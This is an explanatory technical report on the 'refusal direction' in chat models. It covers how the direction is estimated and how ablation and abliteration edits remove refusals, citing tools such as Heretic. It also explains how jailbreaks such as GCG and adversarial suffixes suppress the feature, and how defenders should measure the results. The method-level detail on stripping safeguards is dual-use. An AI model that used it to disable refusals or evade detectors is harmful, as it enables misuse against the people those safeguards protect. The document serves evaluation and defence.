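# Attacks on the refusal feature in language models, and how to judge defences that depend on it

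## The refusal feature and the safety mechanisms that depend on it

A chat model such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma starts out as a base model, a network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Base models do not follow or refuse instructions. Given a question, a base model is likely to produce another question. Developers then train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, which are helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. The part that teaches refusal is called safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt or a change to the model that makes it answer requests it was trained to refuse.

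The refusal feature is a signal inside a language model whose strength largely determines whether the model declines a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) provides the main evidence for it. The paper identified the signal in 13 openly published chat models and showed that changing it alone could turn refusals off and on. Several kinds of safeguard use this signal, so an attack that weakens it may weaken them all.

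### Activations, the residual stream and directions

All of these models are transformers. A transformer takes a text as a row of tokens and passes the row through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters and 80 in the one with 70 billion. For each token at each layer the model computes a list of numbers, the token's activation, which in models of this size runs to a few thousand entries. A layer does not replace the list. One of its components, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens; another, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes the result; and the model adds both outputs to what was already there:

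activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between adds its opposite.

A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the same arithmetic works for a list of four thousand, though nobody can picture the space that arrow is in. Many researchers suspect that language models store concepts as directions in this space, and earlier work had proposed directions for truth, sentiment and humour, among others. If a concept is a direction, then the further an activation reaches along that arrow, the more of the concept is present. Researchers can test this idea by pushing the activation along the arrow, which should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

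### Estimating the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. They ran each model on all of them and recorded its activations at the tokens that follow the instruction. These tokens are part of the chat template and mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that removing these tokens reduced Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9%.

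For every layer and every one of these token positions, the researchers then took the difference in means:

r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Averaging removes what is specific to one prompt. Requests about trespassing and computer viruses share little vocabulary, so the average over harmful requests mostly reflects what they have in common. Subtracting the harmless average then removes what all instructions have in common. The length of the vector r is the distance between the two averages, which makes it a natural size for the interventions in the experiments below.

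This procedure yields 160 candidate vectors for Llama-3 8B, one for each combination of its 32 layers and the five template tokens after the instruction. Arditi and colleagues used separate validation sets of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to choose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful prompts. They discarded candidates that failed to cause refusal when added on harmless prompts, or whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on those prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction close to the output may represent little more than the word "I" at the start of "I cannot". Removing it would stop the model from writing that word without affecting whatever led to the refusal. The selected vectors came from different depths, about a quarter of the way up in Llama-2 70B and more than three quarters in Qwen 72B.

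The authors call their result an existence proof and do not claim that this recipe is the best one. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) varied it in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, where they averaged over 500 prompts on each side and kept one vector for each layer. "The refusal direction" is therefore an estimate of the refusal feature, and two teams working on the same model can hold different estimates. A defence that withstands the removal of one estimate has passed a narrower test than its description may suggest.

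### Adding and ablating a direction

Write r for the chosen vector, u for the same vector scaled to length 1, and x for an activation. Addition strengthens the feature:

x′ = x + r

Arditi and colleagues applied this at the layer from which r came, at every token. Ablation removes the feature:

x′ = x − (x · u) u

Here x · u is the dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and it gives the component of x along u. The researchers applied ablation at every layer and every token because a later layer could otherwise add the component back.

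A two-dimensional example shows the whole operation. Let the activation be (4, 3) and the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The component is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The part of the activation along the direction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), and subtracting it leaves (1.12, −0.84). This remainder has no component along the direction, since 1.12 × 0.6 − 0.84 × 0.8 = 0. Later layers can no longer read anything along (0.6, 0.8), but anything at right angles to it is unchanged. With only two dimensions, the subtraction removes most of the vector, whereas a real model has thousands of other dimensions.

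In the same example, r could be (3, 4), which has length 5 and points along (0.6, 0.8). Adding r to (1.12, −0.84) gives (4.12, 3.16) and raises the component along r from 0 to 5.

However, Yu and colleagues noticed that harmless prompts are not always near zero along the refusal direction. In small early experiments, the model's performance dropped when they simply set the component to zero. Their version of ablation adds back the average component for harmless prompts. If that average were 1 in the example, the activation would end at (1.72, −0.04). Papers call both operations "ablation", so their figures are not always comparable. Abliteration is a permanent form that edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along the refusal direction.

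### The two tests on thirteen models

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their developers had used different methods of safety training, so the result is less likely to be specific to one method.

For the first test, Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction and gave each model 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Ablation reduced refusals in every model. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. The share classed as safe by Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content, fell from 97% to 15%.

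In the second test, the researchers instead added r while the models processed 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

These tests show cause because they change only the component and keep the prompt identical. If the refusal disappears when the component is removed, the refusal depended on it. If the model refuses a request about yoga when the component is added, the component was enough to cause refusal. Observing that the component is large on harmful prompts and small on harmless ones would not show this. Those prompts also differ in topic, vocabulary and tone, and the direction might track any of these without playing a part in refusal. The test prompts did not overlap with those used to estimate and select the vector, so the effect is not an artefact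 of selecting and testing it on the same data.

Measurements suggest that ablation does not stop refusals merely by breaking the model, as any rough enough interference might. On general web text, the prediction error of Llama-3 8B rose only from 2.348 to 2.362 under ablation. The model could also still write a refusal sentence when a user asked for those exact words, so ablation had not just blocked a phrase.

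Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about claiming causation. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they ran similar interventions, with random directions as controls, and took the results as evidence that a direction is relevant to refusal, without claiming to have established causal mediation. (They also found several distinct refusal directions that act like a single control knob.) Their caution seems reasonable, because ablating a direction at every layer and token puts a model into a state it may never reach on its own, and a signal that produces refusal when researchers inject it need not be the only one that does so in normal use.

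Later work supports the basic finding, but the effects of adding and removing the feature vary between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) repeated the addition test and found that refusals generally rose, most strongly in Llama and by varying amounts in other families. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that the newer ones were not uniformly more resistant to removal.

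In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, refusal can also depend on that text. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, away from refusal on 100 harmful instructions that it normally refused every time. With its original chain of thought held fixed, the steered model complied with only 39% of them. It complied with 70% when it had no chain of thought, and with 94% when it could write a new one under steering. Given that new chain of thought with steering switched off, it still complied with 48%. So, at least in this model, part of the refusal depends on text the model has already written, which editing the activations at answer time does not change. These results come from one small model, and the exact percentages may not hold for others.

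### What the direction stands for

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that its "semantic meaning" is unclear. It might represent harm, or danger, or nothing that a person would recognise as a concept. They took the direction from four chat models and found that it was also active in the corresponding base models, strongly on harmful prompts and weakly on harmless ones, even though base models do not refuse harmful requests. Since the direction exists before any refusal training, it is unlikely to have represented refusal originally. Arditi and colleagues suggest that safety training repurposes something the base model already had.

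Zhao and colleagues looked for the two meanings separately in three models. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, and activations at the end of the template grouped by whether the model then refused. Harmful requests that the model accepted help distinguish the two, because their activations grouped with those of other harmful requests at the earlier position but with those of answered harmless requests at the later one.

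An intervention supported the claim that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things. The model was given a harmless instruction followed by a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the right answer is no. Steering along the harmfulness direction, found at the instruction's last token, pushed the model towards yes, while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No". If the two directions represented the same thing, they should have moved the answer the same way.

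The separation between harmfulness and refusal is probably less clean in practice than in that experiment. For Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues' selection rule picked the marker directly after the user's text, one token away from where Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness. Young, reviewing this literature, also takes it to suggest that the usual difference in means mixes the two signals. The distinction still matters a great deal for defence, because the harmfulness signal can stay active when an attack has suppressed refusal, so a safeguard that reads this signal could still detect it.

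### What depends on the feature

The model's own refusals depend most directly on the refusal feature. In the 13 models, few refusals of harmful requests remained once the feature was removed. A developer whose only safeguard is the model's trained behaviour therefore depends on the feature, whether or not anyone planned it.

Detectors can also depend on the refusal feature. A detector flags a prompt, an output or an activation as harmful or as an attack. The kind that needs the least compute is an activation probe, a small classifier that runs on activations the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest design, which multiplies each token's activation by a learned list of weights, averages over the tokens, and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. If the learned weights equal the refusal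 direction, the probe measures only the refusal feature.

Some detectors are designed to read the refusal feature. The one in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. It flags a prompt if the 15 resulting numbers resemble neither those of ordinary harmless requests nor those of ordinary harmful ones. Latent Guard, by Zhao and colleagues, uses the harmfulness signal instead. The detector in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), reads a pattern from earlier in the computation that often persists when an attack has suppressed the final refusal signal.

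The probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini were trained on examples of cyber misuse, without reference to refusal. A probe trained this way may still learn something close to the refusal direction if that direction separates the training examples well, so the designer would have to test for that.

Another defence is training that reinforces the feature. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,000 further harmful requests with refusals as the target answers, plus harmless conversations to keep the models useful. This barely protected Llama-3 8B against ablation, with the attack's success rate falling only from 53.3% to 50.8%. The rate fell from 85.6% to 70% for Mistral 7B, and Gemma 7B improved substantially, from 92.8% to a still high 44.2%. Further refusal training seems mostly to strengthen the same mechanism that ablation disables.

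A defence can also reinforce refusal while the model runs. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) proposes steering that amplifies refusal when an activation already points along the refusal direction, and amplifies acceptance otherwise. If a harmful prompt turned an activation away from refusal, the steering would therefore push the activation further towards acceptance.

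### What an attacker can reach

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can edit them, train them further, share the result, and leave out any detector that was supposed to run alongside the model. Safeguards outside the weights can't stop this attacker, so protection depends entirely on how well the safeguards built into the weights withstand editing and further training.

Access to activations is narrower than access to weights. It lets an attacker read or change the activations while the model runs, but not change the stored weights. Anyone who has the weights also has this access. Someone inside a hosting company could have it too, as could a customer whose provider offers steering as a service. The addition and ablation formulas above describe exactly what this attacker can do on each request.

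Most people who use a model through an app or a programming interface can only send prompts, so they cannot subtract a vector from its activations. To bypass refusals, they have to find words that have a similar effect. Yu and colleagues present evidence that successful jailbreak prompts shift activations against the refusal direction.

Researchers classify attacks as white-box if they use the model's internals and black-box if they use only its replies, but the categories overlap. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) needs the weights to search for a string of tokens to append to a request, but the finished string is plain text that anybody can send. PAIR doesn't need the weights, because a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's answers. Researchers disagree about how well strings found on an open model work on a closed one. Yu and colleagues describe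 GCG prompts as transferable from small open models to large proprietary ones. Arditi and colleagues call such transfer unclear and had trouble finding strings that worked across models. It is safer for a developer with a closed model to assume that some attackers will develop their attacks on an open one.

### Attack success, adaptive attacks and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under an attack, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is part of the definition because changing it changes the rate. When Arditi and colleagues applied ablation to Llama-3 8B, Llama Guard 2 classed 85% of the replies as unsafe. Yu and colleagues got 53.3% for the same model, but they used different requests, the average of three judge models and their own variant of ablation, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

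Counting stock refusal phrases takes less compute than running a judge model, but it is less accurate. On 50 replies from a reasoning model that Yang and colleagues labelled by hand, phrase matching caught 36% of the refusals, while a trained classifier caught 84%. Every attack success rate should also appear with the rate of harmful answers when there is no attack, because Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the requests even without one.

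An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. A defence may do well against earlier published attacks only because none of them was designed to defeat it. *Revisiting JBShield*, for example, presents an attack built around the known design of an earlier detector, JBShield, and then a replacement for that detector. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

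Over-refusal is the opposite failure, declining requests that are harmless. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and no users. Joad and colleagues therefore report two rates side by side:

refusal rate = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

Steering a model harder towards refusal can make it refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. The usual check for this is XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, similar to asking how to kill the lights in a room. Yu and colleagues used 100 of its prompts to compare defences, and one result shows why attack success should not be the only measure. Training Mistral 7B with R2D2, which uses a changing pool of GCG prompts, cut the success rate of GCG from 63.5% to 22.7%, but it also cut the share of XSTest prompts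 the model answered from 92.4% to 80%.

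## Testing whether refusal survives an edit to the weights

Anyone with a model's weights can use abliteration to remove the refusal direction permanently, then run or share the result like any other model. Arditi and colleagues introduced the original form of this edit, which they call weight orthogonalisation. A developer who publishes weights should expect other people to make this edit, and should test how the edited model behaves.

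### Why the edit is equivalent to ablation

A model's weights are mostly matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Only some of them write to the residual stream. These are the embedding matrices, which supply each token's starting activation, and the final matrix in each attention and MLP component. If W is one of these matrices and t is its input, the model adds Wt to the residual stream. The edit replaces W with

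W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

where u is again the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Each column of W is a vector that the component can write, and each entry of the input determines how much of that vector goes in. The term uᵀW lists how far each column reaches along u, so the formula subtracts from every column its component along u.

Suppose W has columns (2, 1) and (5, 0), and u is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example. The columns' components along u are 2 and 3, and subtracting them leaves (0.8, −0.6) and (3.2, −2.4). For the input (2, −1), the original matrix outputs 2 × (2, 1) − (5, 0) = (−1, 2), which ablation would turn into (−1.6, 1.2). The edited matrix outputs the same vector directly, since 2 × (0.8, −0.6) − (3.2, −2.4) = (−1.6, 1.2).

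The same reasoning applies to the whole model. A token's starting activation comes from an edited embedding matrix, so it has no component along u. The first attention component therefore receives the same input as it would under ablation, and the output of its edited matrix has no component along u either. Adding this output to the starting activation gives a vector that also has none, so the argument repeats at every later step. Arditi and colleagues' results for run-time ablation therefore also describe the edited model, and an evaluator can test either version.

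The equivalence holds only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream and any bias added with it. Some public tools edit only certain layers or subtract only a fraction of the component along the refusal direction. A model might behave differently under a partial edit, so a test of the full edit does not cover every tool.

The edit requires only averaging and subtraction, so it needs no training. It uses only lists of harmful and harmless instructions, whereas fine-tuning, the older way to remove refusals, needs harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3 8B. They had Mistral 7B, a model that seldom refuses, write the answers, and kept 243 pairs after filtering. About ten minutes of fine-tuning reduced the share of replies with a refusal phrase to 0%, compared with 1% under ablation, and the share that Llama Guard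 2 classed as safe to 8%, compared with 15%. Fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but assembling the examples took more work. The weight edit cost less than $5 of compute for a model with 70 billion parameters.

### The system prompt in the 2024 results

Arditi and colleagues also tested edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own classifier for judging whether an attack succeeded. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, the text an operator places before the conversation, but the researchers also ran the edited models without it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and the last column shows GCG with a separate string for each request.

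| Model | No attack | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | – |

These models are now old, and their rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the lesson about testing still applies. An evaluator who followed the benchmark's rules and kept the system prompt would have measured an attack success rate of 4.4% for Llama-2 70B and concluded that it withstood the edit. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the system prompt, which raises the rate to 62.9%, so the higher figure is the relevant one for published weights.

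The wording of the system prompt does not fully explain the gap. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's contains only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models lowered the attack success rate only from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model. Across 12 system prompt conditions, the rate averaged 30.0% for the edited Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The result from a single system prompt can therefore be far from the average for some models and close to it for others.

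A system prompt could bring refusals back even after the edit, perhaps because the edited Llama-2 models could still follow an instruction to avoid harmful content, much as ablated Llama-3 could still write a refusal sentence on request. Arditi and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would fit with a model having more than one way to refuse, a possibility that needs its own tests.

### What the edit does to other abilities

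The edit had little effect on most general benchmarks. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, compared with 79.9% before the edit. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 90.8%, down from 91.2%. Most changes across the 13 models were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

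The edit had a more consistent effect on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower, with Llama-3 70B falling from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues note that many of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. One question assumed that the government was hiding the truth about alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B corrected this assumption, while the edited model suggested reasons for the secrecy. The refusal direction may therefore also help models correct users.

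### Newer tools and models

In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tested four public tools on 16 chat models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. One of them, Heretic, automates the choices an expert would otherwise make. It tries many versions of the edit and scores each by how many refusals remain and how much the model's predictions on harmless prompts have changed. Heretic worked on all 16 models, including one that is not a transformer. The other three tools each worked on 5 to 11 models, although Young did not try every combination.

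Young measured refusals for eight of the models after editing them with Heretic. On 100 harmful requests, Zephyr 7B refused 2, Llama-3.1 8B refused 24 and StableLM 2 12B refused 54. These counts alone don't show which models resist the edit better, because Young gives no refusal rates for the unedited models. Zephyr's developers had deliberately removed safety alignment from its training data, so it may have rarely refused even before the edit. Young also counted refusals by matching stock phrases, a method that turned out to be unreliable for these models.

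The effect on ability depended on both the tool and the model. Young had pre-edit scores for three models. Yi-1.5 9B's score on GSM8K fell from 70.9% to 52.1% after Heretic edited it, but was 72.4% after an edit by DECCP and 70.5% after one by ErisForge, both simpler tools. Mistral 7B's score changed by less than a percentage point under all three. Each result comes from a single run, but the fall in Yi's score is far larger than the benchmark's margin of error.

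Young suggests that refusal may overlap with mathematical reasoning inside the model. The evidence is weak, since two of the three tools left Yi's maths score almost unchanged, and the damage may come from the particular edit Heretic made. It is also unclear whether the simpler tools, DECCP and ErisForge, preserve ability better, because Young measured refusals only for Heretic. The other two may have done less damage because they removed less of the refusal behaviour. A fair comparison would measure ability at the same remaining refusal rate.

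### Reasoning models

Reasoning models might be harder to edit because they can consider a request at length before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested four open reasoning models. Three had learned to reason by imitating the output of larger models. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall and apply safety policies in its chain of thought.

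The researchers estimated the refusal direction differently from the 2024 work. They compared prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered, drawing both groups from harmful or borderline requests. They computed one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from all the tokens in the chain of thought.

To score the answers they used StrongREJECT, in which a judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. The ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1:

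score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) ÷ 2

A refusal counts as 1 in this formula, so any refused request scores 0. A reply that does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

Ablation sharply reduced refusals in all four models on 487 held-out prompts. The table gives the percentage of results that scored below 0.4, which the researchers counted as refusals.

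| Model | Before | End-of-prompt direction | Chain-of-thought direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Deliberative alignment therefore did not protect GPT-OSS-20B. After ablation, the model could still mention legal concerns in its chain of thought, but then interpret the request as innocent and answer it. A permanent edit affects the chain of thought as well as the final answer, so developers cannot rely on the reasoning to restore the refusal.

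The attack was less reliable on 24 harder prompts that all four models had always refused. With the chain-of-thought direction, the average score after ablation was 0.89 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but 0.50 for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for GPT-OSS-20B. With the end-of-prompt direction, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only 0.29, so an evaluator who tried only that direction would have greatly underestimated the attack.

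Ablation also reduced ability more in reasoning models than in the older chat models. Scores on tests of competition maths, graduate-level science and difficult general reasoning typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms, so a model that had answered 50% of the questions correctly would then answer between 35% and 47.5%. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

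This is plausible, but part of the difference may come from how each team chose its direction. Arditi and colleagues rejected any candidate that noticeably changed predictions on harmless prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a looser check on ability, choosing the layer that produced the most compliance with harmful requests while most replies remained coherent and complete. A more careful attacker might find an edit that does less damage, so a developer should not rely on the loss of ability as protection.

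### How common edited models have become

Fine-tuning could already remove refusals when Arditi and colleagues published their simpler method in 2024, so they argued that it did not substantially change the risk of publishing weights. But the method has since become much more popular. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. The report also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that abliterated models outnumber models with safeguards removed in other ways.

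The number of models does not show how many people use them, or for what. The models run on users' own computers, so developers cannot see the requests. Most of the evidence of misuse is anecdotal. For example, a user on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. Legitimate uses include security research and attack simulations run by law enforcement. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable.

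Heretic has made the edit much easier. According to WXXI News, it needs only two lines of instructions and can take a few minutes, and the head of one AI security company says a $400 laptop is enough. This probably applies only to small models. Young's runs took between 33 and 109 minutes per model on data-centre hardware.

People who can only send prompts can still use an edited model without downloading it, if a company hosts one. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes the latest model from Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, which launched it at the end of August 2026. The company built it on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released only weeks earlier. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that customers can use the service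 through a web browser or a programming interface.

The company says its service helps defenders reproduce attacks and test their systems, and it offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits. Critics expect people to use the models to cause harm. SC Media reports that the company is working to prevent violent uses but has not introduced robust identity checks.

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in West Point's counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, discusses abliteration as a problem in terrorist misuse of AI. Members of the US House of Representatives attended an NCITE demonstration of abliterated models in late April 2026. One of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available such software was.

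### What to measure after the edit

After editing a model, a defender should measure how often it refuses, how harmful its answers are and how capable it is, and compare each result with the unedited model's.

Counting refusal phrases can record a successful attack when the model did not comply, or a refusal when it did. Arditi and colleagues give examples of both from their edited models. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one model explained that the Earth is round, without using a refusal phrase. Another opened with a stock refusal and then outlined how to break into a secure facility.

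These errors can greatly change the measured refusal rate. Young checked 900 replies from six edited models with a classifier that distinguishes refusals from answers with disclaimers. The measured share of replies that were not refusals rose from 72.2% with phrase matching to 95.7% with the classifier. Phrase matching had flagged about 250 replies as refusals, but the classifier labelled only about 28 of those as refusals. Many of the others were answers that included a warning.

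The largest gap was for Qwen2.5 7B. Phrase matching found that it refused half of the requests, while the classifier found no refusals at all. This model had seemed fairly resistant in Young's main results, with 42 refusals out of 100, but much of that resistance may have come from the phrase count. (The two tests used different prompts, so they are not directly comparable.)

Young also tried removing general words such as "illegal" from the list of phrases. This raised the measured share of non-refusals to 96.8%, close to the classifier's figure, but the shorter list missed about 72% of the replies that the classifier labelled as refusals. Two methods can therefore agree on the overall rate while disagreeing about which replies are refusals. Checking a sample of replies by hand is worthwhile, since the classifier can be wrong too.

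A low refusal rate also does not mean the answers are dangerous. One edited model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a confident recipe that Llama Guard 2 classed as safe. A judge that rewards specific and convincing text might give such a reply a high score even if the instructions would not work. For the most serious subjects, a subject expert needs to check whether the answers would help an attacker.

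Ability tests should include problems that take several steps, because the largest losses in these studies were in mathematics and reasoning. They should also record how often the model fails to finish. With the end-of-prompt direction, GPT-OSS-20B left 39.9% of its outputs unfinished on the 24 hardest prompts, sometimes because it was stuck in a loop. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored the unfinished outputs as 0, which gave an average score of 0.56. Among the finished outputs, the average works out at about 0.94. An attacker with the weights can run the model again until it finishes, so the higher figure is closer to the risk.

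## Testing whether prompts alone can suppress the feature

A model's activations depend on the prompt, so a user who can only send prompts may still find wording that leaves the refusal feature weak when the model starts its reply. Developers who keep the weights private therefore need to test how far prompts can weaken the feature.

### How one suffix lowered the feature in Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model answer when an attacker appends it to a harmful request. They took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and ran the model on each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The random suffix is a control, because any extra text puts more tokens between the request and the reply, and that alone might weaken the feature.

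They measured the feature at the last token of the prompt by its cosine similarity with the refusal direction:

cosine similarity = (x · u) ÷ (length of x)

Cosine similarity is the activation's component along the direction divided by the activation's length, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The activation (4, 3) from the earlier example has a component of 4.8 along (0.6, 0.8) and a length of 5, so its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.96.

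The similarity was high for the harmful instructions and stayed high with a random suffix, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level for 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. An attention component consists of several parallel heads, each of which writes to the residual stream a weighted average of information from the current token and those before it. The researchers projected each head's output onto the refusal direction and selected the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. These heads normally put most of their attention weight on the request. With the adversarial suffix, that weight shifted from the request to the suffix, and the heads' contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

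For example, suppose an attention head would add 5 to the component along the refusal direction if it attended only to the request, and nothing if it attended only to other tokens. If the head gives the request 80% of its attention, it adds 0.8 × 5 = 4. If a suffix reduces that share to 20%, the head adds only 1. The full request is still in the prompt, but later layers receive much less of the signal that would lead to a refusal.

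This study covers one small model and one suffix, and the researchers call it preliminary. They also observed the heads without changing them, so the shift in attention may not explain the whole effect.

### Whether other attacks lower the feature too

Yu and colleagues tested four attacks on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Two were GCG and PAIR. The others were AutoDAN, which varies the wording of a prompt with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks, a fixed set of templates that people wrote by hand. The researchers applied each attack to 400 harmful requests and kept the prompts that succeeded. For every layer they then calculated the average shift:

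shift = (average activation on the attack prompts) − (average activation on the original requests)

If an attack works like ablation, this shift should point away from the refusal direction. It did so for all four attacks in all three models, in every layer except the earliest. To find out how much agreement would occur by chance, the researchers split their harmful and harmless prompts at random into two groups and used the difference between the group averages as a comparison direction. The shift matched the reversed refusal direction much more closely than it matched this comparison direction.

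These methods have a similar effect despite being so different. The shift does not prove that the attacks succeed by lowering the feature, however, because an attack prompt also changes the activations in other ways. The researchers kept only successful prompts, so the measurement also cannot show whether failed ones move the activations just as far.

Their second experiment is a stronger test. They ran the successful attack prompts again but set the refusal feature back to its usual level for harmful requests:

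x′ = x − (x · u) u + m u

Here m is the average component along u when the model processes the original requests. Suppose m is 5, u is still (0.6, 0.8), and an attack leaves the activation at (2, 1). The component along u is then 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6), and adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) gives (3.8, 3.4). This restores the component to 5 but leaves the part at right angles to u at (0.8, −0.6), as it was after the attack.

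Restoration therefore reverses one effect of the attack and leaves the others in place. A jailbreak that worked mainly through those other effects should still succeed after restoration. Instead, success rates fell dramatically, and Yu and colleagues conclude that restoration effectively disables all four attacks.

Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so restoration might block jailbreaks only because it makes the model refuse almost everything. The closest check in the paper is a test of general quality, in which Llama-3 8B's score changed from 65.9% to 65.5% on MMLU and from 7.24 to 7.07 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. A model that refused everything would have scored badly on MT-Bench. However, the paper's table labels these results with its abbreviation for ablation, while the text describes restoration, so it is not entirely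 clear which operation produced them. A defender who repeats the experiment should also restore the feature on harmless prompts and count the refusals.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) extended the measurement to six attacks. It added PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, and FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reordering its text. On 200 harmful prompts, all six attacks lowered the feature's activation in most cases, by up to 83%.

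That figure is the largest reduction in cosine similarity, which can fall even when the component along the refusal direction does not. If the component stays at 4.8 while an attack adds unrelated content that doubles the activation's length from 5 to 10, the similarity drops from 0.96 to 0.48. An evaluator should record both the similarity and the component, since a defence that measures the component might still work when the similarity has halved.

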